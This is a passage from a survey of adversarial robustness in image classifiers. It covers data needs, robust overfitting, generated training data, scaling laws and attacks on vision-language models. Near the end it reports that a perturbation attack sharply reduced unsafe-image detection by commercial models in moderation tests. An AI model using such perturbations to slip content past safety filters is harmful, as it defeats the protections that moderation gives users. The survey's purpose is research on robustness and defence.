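Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that their bound might not apply to photographs. The noise in real images might be much smaller than in their model, and an algorithm with some built-in knowledge of images could do well on them while failing for most other values of θ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap to a broader family of Gaussian models. But in *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most of the theory relied on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

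### Binary data and thresholding

The gap can disappear with other kinds of data. In another task from Schmidt and colleagues, every input value is +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The two classes have opposite patterns of these values, and each value in an example matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ.

Suppose there are 10,000 values and τ = 0.2, so each value agrees 70% of the time. A linear classifier that uses one labelled example as its weights gives new positive examples an average score of 1,600 with a spread of about 100, so it is almost always right. An attack with budget ε lowers the score by 10,000ε, so it fools the classifier on typical examples once ε exceeds 0.16. Perfect weights would raise that limit only to 0.4. Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust linear classifier again takes on the order of √d examples, up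 to a logarithmic factor, at budgets close to the largest any linear classifier can withstand.

A slightly different classifier doesn't need the extra examples. It rounds each input value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and then applies the same weights. Changes smaller than 1 don't affect the rounded values, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy, and one example is enough for both.

Schmidt and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST by replacing a network's first layer with fixed thresholds. One new unit outputs max(0, x − ε) for a pixel of brightness x, so its output stays at zero when a black pixel changes by up to ε. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. Against perturbations of up to 0.1, it came close to the best robustness then published, even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values, thresholds made no significant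 difference.

The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the architecture. If a layer's output is already unaffected by the attacker's changes, the model doesn't have to learn from data that those changes don't matter. This also makes MNIST a poor guide to other image datasets.

### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether real images show a similar gap by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They measured robustness with a 20-step gradient attack and, for each subset, kept the best result from several training budgets and network sizes.

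On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough for both accuracies to level off, and standard accuracy did so with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

A network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset fitted the training images even under attack. On test images, it had about 87% standard accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, roughly 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images. On MNIST, the gap between training and test images was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%.

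As in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, most of the failures under attack were on new images, which fits a shortage of data better than poor optimisation or too small a network. But the experiments measure how much data adversarial training needs, and a better algorithm might need less. They also don't show that the lower bound for Gaussian classes holds for photographs.

### Inputs without labels

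Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, and robustness may not need many of them. A classifier should give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image, whatever the correct answer is. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that unlabelled examples can do most of the work in the Gaussian task. Their method, self-training, has three steps:

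1. Train a classifier on the few labelled examples.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled examples.
3. Train the final classifier on those guesses.

In the worked case, one labelled example gives a classifier that guesses nearly every label correctly, so sixteen unlabelled examples then improve robustness as much as sixteen labelled ones. The guesses are useful even if a third of them are wrong. The average of the examples still points towards θ, but it is only a third as long with the same amount of noise, so the learner needs nine times as many examples.

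Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary classification needs. It also needs unlabelled examples, and their number is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples that averaging would require. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proved a similar result for the same task.

Irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient. When only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples come from the two classes and the rest are noise, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α². If one in ten is relevant, the learner needs a hundred times as many unlabelled examples, including ten times as many relevant ones.

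Photographs seem to behave similarly. On SVHN, replacing guessed labels with the true ones raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. But extra images did not make the network robust without a robust objective. When Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 additional images for ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10, the network reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. So the theory replaces a shortage of labels with a shortage of inputs, and the standard objective remains a separate problem.

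### When more data lowers accuracy

More examples don't always help an adversarially trained model. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that their effect on test error depends on the attacker's strength. With a weak attacker, more data consistently lowers the error. With a strong attacker, more data may lower the error at first but then raises it. With an attacker of medium strength, the error can fall, rise and then fall again as data is added. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in Gaussian and binary tasks, more data can also widen the gap between robust and ordinary models' accuracy on unaltered inputs.

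Suppose there are 10,000 features, each equal to 0.3 times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.5. A cautious learner multiplies each feature by the label, averages over the training data, and uses the feature only if this average is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

With one training example, about 42% of the features pass with the right sign and 21% with the wrong sign, so the classifier is very accurate on unaltered inputs. With 1,000 examples, every average is close to 0.3 and no feature passes, so the classifier has no features to use. An ordinary learner that uses every feature would keep improving with more data.

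The extra data shows that the attacker can reverse every feature. The learner's early accuracy depended on overestimating how reliable some features were, and was never robust. This effect is therefore a weak objection to blaming limited data for adversarial examples. Attackers in these tasks are strong enough to erase the difference between the classes, which the usual limits on changes to photographs don't allow. Chen and colleagues also identified when more data starts to narrow the gap again.

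### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

Schmidt and colleagues did not settle whether robustness requires extra examples when an algorithm must work for every distribution. Learning theorists usually answer such questions using the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with d inputs and a bias, the VC dimension is d + 1. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

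*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) noted that the best general bounds on the number of examples needed for robust learning grew exponentially with the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced this to linear growth. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The result holds for any set of allowed changes, even if no classifier in the family is perfectly robust.

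This doesn't contradict the Gaussian result, because a guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one. In the worked case, which is an easy task, one example gives high standard accuracy and 16 give high robust accuracy. For linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs, a guarantee covering all distributions requires on the order of 10,000 examples with or without an attacker.

Adversarial training alone doesn't achieve these bounds. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 for which adversarial training fails however much data it gets. Any other method that outputs a single member of the family fails too. The new algorithms instead combine many robustly trained classifiers by majority vote.

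For each subset of the training examples, Hanneke and Shaeiri's version finds the classifier in the family with the fewest errors under attack. These classifiers then vote on each new input. Suppose the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. Then every classifier whose subset includes a given example is correct on all allowed changes to that example, so only classifiers whose subsets leave it out can be wrong on those changes. By counting how often this can happen, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that if one removes each example in turn and classifies it with a vote based on the rest, the number of robust mistakes is at most 60 times the VC dimension, no matter how large the training set is.

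A random sample of the subsets is enough in practice, but it may still have to be very large. Its size grows with the dual VC dimension, a related quantity that can be almost 2^(d+1) for a family with VC dimension d. Montasser proved that an algorithm that uses robust training as a subroutine can fail, however many examples it has, if it runs the subroutine fewer times than the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are about equal, so a modest number of subsets is enough.

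These theorems don't show how much data image networks need. The VC dimension of a network generally grows with its number of weights, so the bounds guarantee nothing for a network with millions of weights trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The theorems also assume that robust training finds the best classifier exactly. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting might make adversarially trained networks more robust on new images, but they didn't test it.

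Requiring less robustness can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* requires a classifier to be right only on all but a small fraction of the allowed changes. It constructs families of classifiers for which this takes no more data than ordinary learning, however small the fraction. But attackers search for the rare changes that cause errors, so a classifier could meet this weaker standard and still fail under attack.

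### Computation as the obstacle

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argued that a shortage of data is probably not the main problem. Suppose one of N candidate classifiers is robust. A bad candidate is unlikely to do well on many random examples, so a learner that tests every candidate needs only on the order of log N examples. The Gaussian task effectively has about 2^d possible class means, so on the order of d examples are enough. This is more than the √d that averaging needs, but the argument also applies to many other tasks.

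The limit may be less reassuring for photographs. If a neural network can generate the images of each class, log N grows roughly with the number of weights in that network. A network that generates realistic images can have millions of weights, far more than the number of pictures in CIFAR-10.

Testing 2^d candidates is also infeasible. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a linear classifier solves when there is no attacker. A modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier for this task. To hide the robust classifier, they started with Gaussian noise and made the two classes differ along a few random directions, where each class still matches many of the noise's moments.

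They proved that no efficient algorithm can find this solution if it learns only from averages over the data. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, learn this way. The number of averages needed grows exponentially with the dimension, even when each average is extremely precise and the classifier only has to be robust to tiny changes.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covered every efficient algorithm but relied on a standard cryptographic assumption. In its classification task, one class consists of truly random strings of bits and the other of outputs from a pseudo-random generator. Anyone who knows the generator's secret key can tell the classes apart quickly, even after large changes to the input. Without the key, an efficient algorithm can do little better than guess,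 although the number of examples needed to determine the key is only proportional to its length.

Adding one small input that reveals the label makes ordinary classification easy. An attacker can erase that input, leaving only the cryptographic problem. An efficient learner is then accurate but fragile, even though the data are enough to identify a robust classifier that runs quickly.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) studies tasks in which robust classification is possible but computationally inefficient. Training alone could not solve such a task, even if someone supplied a robust classifier, because the model would also need enough computing time to run it.

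All of these tasks are artificial. In the hardest of them, efficient learners do little better than chance under attack. CIFAR-10 can't be like those, because the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench classifies about 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. Limits on computation might still explain part of the remaining gap, but no one has shown that they do.

### Model size

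Model size may be another obstacle. A model can usually fit n training examples with about n parameters. But Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy examples smoothly can take about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Ignoring logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

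√(nd/p).

To keep this constant from growing, p must be at least of order nd. If every value in an image counted as a full dimension, nd would be about 154 million for the CIFAR-10 training set, and a model with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least of order 10.

The proof uses concentration of measure, which makes a smooth function take nearly the same value at almost every point. If the labels are random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n of them with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. Geometric arguments that robustness is impossible often use the same fact, but here it gives a lower bound on the number of parameters that robustness requires.

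Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law implies that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that it needs 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They called these estimates highly speculative. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

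The law also applies only to models that fit noise. In the case with two Gaussian classes, the labels contain almost no noise, and a linear classifier with 10,000 weights stays robust no matter how many examples it learns from. Bubeck and Sellke point out that when labels are noisy, stopping training early can avoid the need for a larger model.

For a model of fixed size, more data makes it harder to fit noisy labels smoothly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes this as big data hurting robust interpolation. The paper also proves that, for any distribution on a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions, regardless of the number of parameters. This bound is weak in high dimensions. With 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004.

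Later papers removed several restrictions on the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to a logarithm, for networks with one hidden layer, without Bubeck and Sellke's limit on the size of the weights. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another, as in a sequence. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classification, showing that if a classifier with too few parameters fits its training data, it must have either a score that changes steeply with the input or weak confidence in its answers.

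A smooth fit to the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noisy labels can have a small error on its training examples even under attack. Its error on new examples still can't fall below the noise level, so a gap between training and test error remains.

A large model is not automatically smooth either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are networks with a trained last layer and random earlier layers. These models stay fragile at every size, while a related type of model reaches the smoothness that the law allows once it has about nd parameters.

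## What more data has achieved under adversarial training

To test whether photograph classifiers are fragile because their training sets are too small, researchers can keep the worst-case objective and add images. This test is more direct than theorems about artificial data, which can't settle the question for photographs. If a lack of data limits robustness, a network trained on too few images should memorise them, and more images should make it more robust on new ones.

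### Robust overfitting

Continuing ordinary training after a network fits its training images perfectly usually does no harm. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that continuing adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their network's robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after they first lowered the step size, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

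They called this robust overfitting, and it also occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they continued to train a published ImageNet network, its robust accuracy under a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means tracking robust accuracy on images held out of training and keeping the best version of the network. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES on the same attack. Earlier stopping, rather than the new objective, apparently explains why TRADES had seemed almost ten points better than plain adversarial training.

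On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, blanking out parts of the training images and blending pairs of images, but none of these raised the peak by more than half a percentage point. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs raised it from 53.3% to 59.8%. Wider networks had higher peaks, but changing the width did not stop the decline.

This suggests a shortage of data, although Rice and colleagues did not determine the cause. With the extra photographs, robust accuracy also varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. At the end of training it averaged 52.9%, no better than early stopping alone.

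### Half a million extra photographs

Those photographs came from Carmon and colleagues, who had tested their self-training method on CIFAR-10 the year before. They took the photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most pictures in that collection don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They then took the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image.

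With these images, robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, the objective this work built on. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracy figures may be somewhat high because they were measured with attacks older than AutoAttack.

About half the gain came from the first 100,000 images. The network needed few labels, as the theory had suggested. With labels for only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus the unlabelled photographs, it was more robust than networks trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The unlabelled photographs helped even when half of them were irrelevant. Adding altered copies of the labelled images, made by standard methods, gave essentially no gain. With uncurated images from the same source, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reported a four-point gain over the previous best.

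### Images from generative models

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. By then the best network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, tried to close this gap using only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a generative model to produce similar pictures, then used them in place of extra photographs in Carmon and colleagues' self-training method.

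With 100 million generated pictures, the new network did slightly better than the one trained with extra photographs. A small ResNet-18 trained this way reached 58.50%, more than the much larger network had reached without extra data.

The images don't have to be realistic. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and sampled from it, and even the very blurry images this produced added 0.93 points. New images seem to help when they differ from the training images but still resemble the classes. When they blended pairs of training images, about 90% of the results were closer to a training image than to any test image or other blend, and only 4% were closest to a test image. Of the images from a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image.

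Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model whose pictures look no different to a person but are statistically closer to real ones, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Wang and colleagues also trained their generator only on CIFAR-10, and were the first to pass 70% robust accuracy without outside images.

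| Method | Images added to the original 50,000 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, tested by Carmon and colleagues | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million generated | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million generated | 91.98% | 65.54% |
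| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Not all of this progress comes from data, because the last four networks were larger than the first two and the most robust ones also trained for longer. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of data by training one type of network, a WideResNet-28-10, for the same number of steps with different numbers of generated images:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | Robust accuracy at the end |
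|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

This is strong evidence that robust overfitting comes from repeating too few images. With 50,000 generated images, the network trained on each about 280 times and still overfitted. With 500,000, it trained on each about 28 times and the decline disappeared.

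The gains in the table are small beyond half a million images, partly because the network didn't train long enough to use the extra images. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the training time slightly lowered peak robust accuracy.

The generator learned only from CIFAR-10's original 50,000 images, so the images it produces contain no new observations of cats or ships. The original images, together with the generator's built-in assumptions about images, were enough for 70% robust accuracy, while adversarial training on the originals alone reached less than 60%. At least some of the apparent shortage of data therefore comes from how the classifier learns from the images, so these results don't quite show that CIFAR-10 has too few of them.

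### A scaling law for robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this approach could go by training WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The generated images came from seven sources, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, and each run used between 5 million and 100 million of them. The networks saw almost every image only once, so robust overfitting through repetition was not a concern.

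They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Image quality affects two of the terms:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images therefore raise the final loss and reduce the benefit of adding more images. The other fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. With exponents this small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

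For the largest of these networks and 100 million of the best images, the three terms of L are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a line to their results that puts robust accuracy at roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, or about 71% in this case. By the same formula, an unlimited network would add about 5 points, unlimited images 8, and perfect image quality 6, for a predicted ceiling of 90%. The number and quality of the images together account for about 14 of the 29 points that separate this network from perfect robustness.

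The ceiling is a long extrapolation. A second formula, which fitted the poorest images better, implies a ceiling of about 87%. Perfect quality is also hard to interpret, because researchers usually compute FID by comparing generated images with the training set. A generator that copied the training images would have an almost perfect FID and add nothing. Gowal and colleagues had earlier found that one of their generators had a better FID than the diffusion model, but its images produced a less robust network (58.17% against 60.73%).

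The formula was more useful for planning at scales closer to the experiments. It implied that model size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, and that the 2023 record network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images drawn from 300 million different ones, with original CIFAR-10 images mixed in. It set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% standard accuracy.

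They estimated that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is several hundred million times what their best network used, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. According to the formula, the network would need trillions of weights and tens of trillions of images. Part of the computation comes from attacking every image during training, which makes each step take about nine times as many operations as an ordinary one.

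### When an attack changes the right answer

A ceiling of 90% could mean that some vulnerability is unavoidable, as the geometric account holds. Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, that attacks make some images harder for people to classify too. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team tried to classify these attacked images without a time limit and got about 64% right on average, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions.

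If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a horse so that people took it for a dog.

Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth judge to identify the images that no longer fitted their labels. They counted an image as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

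This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters an image's true label. It also limits what we can conclude from the distances between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, because an altered horse can look like a dog without being close to any dog photograph in the dataset. Some training images have the same problem. After the weaker attack used in training, the horse looked partly like a dog, but its label was still "horse". The worst-case objective can therefore push a network towards the wrong answer.

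The study was small, and its judges knew the project. They also got roughly a tenth of the unaltered images wrong, so some of their errors came from the tiny, blurry pictures rather than from the attack. The attacks targeted the network, so the results don't show how well people would resist attacks designed to fool them. The match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, since the ceiling comes from one family of networks and one training method.

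Even so, the ceiling is weak evidence that vulnerability is unavoidable, because some of the remaining errors are on mislabelled images. It also doesn't support the view that the problem is simply a shortage of data. More and better images would help, but people don't need trillions of labelled pictures to recognise a slightly altered horse. The enormous amount of resources predicted to be necessary suggests that current networks and training methods learn robustness very inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and called for better algorithms and architectures.

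### The record in 2026

Since then, the CIFAR-10 record has risen by only about 1.6 points, to the 75.28% that Bunzel reported in July 2026. The record network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one and uses MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies an already robust network so that small deviations of its internal signals from their averages have no effect. The gain therefore came from changing the trained network, not from more images or longer training. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's review under this budget dates from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on the leaderboard.

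The best robust accuracy on ImageNet in Bunzel's review is 62.12% under a budget of 4/255, from a large Swin Transformer that also uses MeanSparse. Generated images have helped much less there. When Gowal and colleagues added them to the training of a ResNet-152, an older type of network, its robust accuracy rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer described earlier reached 56.12%. Newer architectures and training recipes therefore seem to explain more of the progress on ImageNet than generated data do, although no single experiment separates their effects.

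Adversarial training has also been applied to much larger image collections. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, compared three related models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Under attack, the ordinary model averaged 1.0 across four benchmarks. A version whose image-processing part had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet averaged 20.1, and one with adversarial training on web-scale data averaged 61.5. But the web-scale model was also trained against an attack budget four times as large and had further adversarial training on following instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra images alone.

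McDonald and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 scaling law, still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved. They tried giving models more computation at inference instead. In their experiments, this mainly helped models that adversarial training had already made fairly robust.

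## Data diversity and quality without adversarial training

In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, adding half a million small photographs to the training data made networks more robust only when the training objective included robustness. But recent image models are trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of varied photographs. If adversarial examples came only from gaps in the data, datasets of that size might remove them without any change to the objective.

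### Thirty-six models and visible changes

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published image classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested each classifier on six kinds of altered image: random colour changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, manipulations with objects from another photo collection, common corruptions, and artistic renditions. For each kind, they measured the attack success rate, the share of images the model classified correctly before the change that it got wrong afterwards.

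Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.16 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.39 points lower. But larger models tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each figure includes part of the other's effect. To separate the two, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

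With model size held fixed, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a point. Going from the smallest training set to the largest lowers it by about 2 points, compared with about 13 in the simple fit.

Data still made some difference. Among models with the same architecture that had all learned from captioned web images, those with more training data were almost always more robust. But the number of images doesn't measure how carefully they were selected. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, a family of models that learned without labels from 142 million curated images. They succeeded slightly more often against two models trained on about 155 times as many web images. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that curation can matter more than volume.

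The evidence for curation is weaker than it looks. For a model with DINOv2's size and data, the joint formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20%, which is about 10 points higher than DINOv2's actual rate. But the gap is even larger for a SwinV2 model trained with ordinary labels on 14 million images, which had a rate of 16.8% against a prediction of about 30%. DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its objective and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of curation.

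A more basic limit is that none of these changes is an adversarial example in the strict sense, because they are visible, have no size limit and don't use the model's gradients. They preserve the subject of the picture, since six people classified more than 93% of images correctly even under a severe mask. But most of them are closer to random noise than to a worst-case attack, and networks withstand random noise much better.

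One of the experiments included the changes in training. An ordinary ResNet-50 was among the weakest models, but after three passes through a training set in which half the images were masked, it came close to human accuracy on masked images. The improvement extended to masks of other shapes and sizes but not to new colour schemes.

### The same kinds of model under small perturbations

DINOv2's advantage largely disappears under worst-case attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that a small DINOv2 model withstood flipping, blurring, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that plain projected gradient descent ruined its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also found DINOv2 extremely vulnerable. The paper's 30-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, disrupts the model's features without using any information about the downstream task.

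*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reported a milder result for detectors of AI-generated pictures. Even with full access to the model, attacks on a detector built on DINOv2 succeeded at most 62% of the time, though that is still too high to call the detector robust. The paper suggests that DINOv2's training gives it unusually stable features.

The results for CLIP are clearer. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a new picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attacked it on 15 datasets with a budget of 4/255. Its standard accuracy on ImageNet was 76.6%, but its robust accuracy was 0% on all 15 datasets. This fits the earlier argument about the standard objective, since web pictures almost never contain patterns designed to fool CLIP.

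Larger models are also vulnerable. McDonald and colleagues tested two on 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool different models. Accuracy fell from 57% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and from 63.5% to 27% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. A much smaller model with web-scale adversarial training got 62% right with or without the perturbations, but it chose from only 30 answers instead of 1,000.

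Attackers who can compute a model's gradients do more damage. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such attacks lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a visual question benchmark from 42.00% to 8.67%. The accuracy of a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words fell from 72.00% to 0.33%.

Commercial models are vulnerable too, even when attackers have no access to their gradients. The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) fooled GPT-5.5 64% of the time when the model answered without reasoning and 70% when it reasoned at high effort. In an image moderation test, the same attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described a perturbed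 picture of a panda as a dog.

We can infer little about causes from these results, because outsiders don't know what data and objectives the companies used. But the results make it unlikely that the scale of current training is enough on its own to prevent adversarial examples.

### Changing the objective and the data separately

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, varied the objective and the data separately. They trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, then briefly on CIFAR-10 itself. With adversarial training in both stages, the network had 57.4% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone. Standard accuracy was almost the same, at about 87%. Without adversarial training in the first stage,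 the extra photographs brought no substantial robustness.

The extra photographs didn't have to show the same things as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from pre-training, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. They also froze all but the last layer of the pre-trained network and trained that layer on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which gave 46.6% robust accuracy. Much of what the network had learned about resisting perturbations therefore carried over to new classes.

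Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on a far larger scale. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, take the finished CLIP model and adversarially train it for a short time on ImageNet. TeCoA uses the class names as a guide, while FARE uses no labels. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked pictures from the start, using a web collection of more than a billion images. The table gives results for ImageNet and for Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, with a budget of 4/255:

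| Model | Images attacked in training | ImageNet, standard and robust accuracy | Stanford Cars, standard and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 76.6% and 0% | 79.4% and 0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 74.9% and 42.5% | 37.8% and 8.5% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 70.8% and 35.4% | 63.8% and 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | Web pictures | 74.8% and 60.0% | 91.7% and 88.0% |

A short period of adversarial training on ImageNet, a tiny fraction of the data CLIP had already seen, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0% to around 40%. But little of that robustness carried over to images of cars, where ΔCLIP, which was trained on varied attacked images, did far better. Variety was not enough on satellite images, where ΔCLIP had only 5.0% robust accuracy, compared with FARE's 11.1%, and its standard accuracy was also low.

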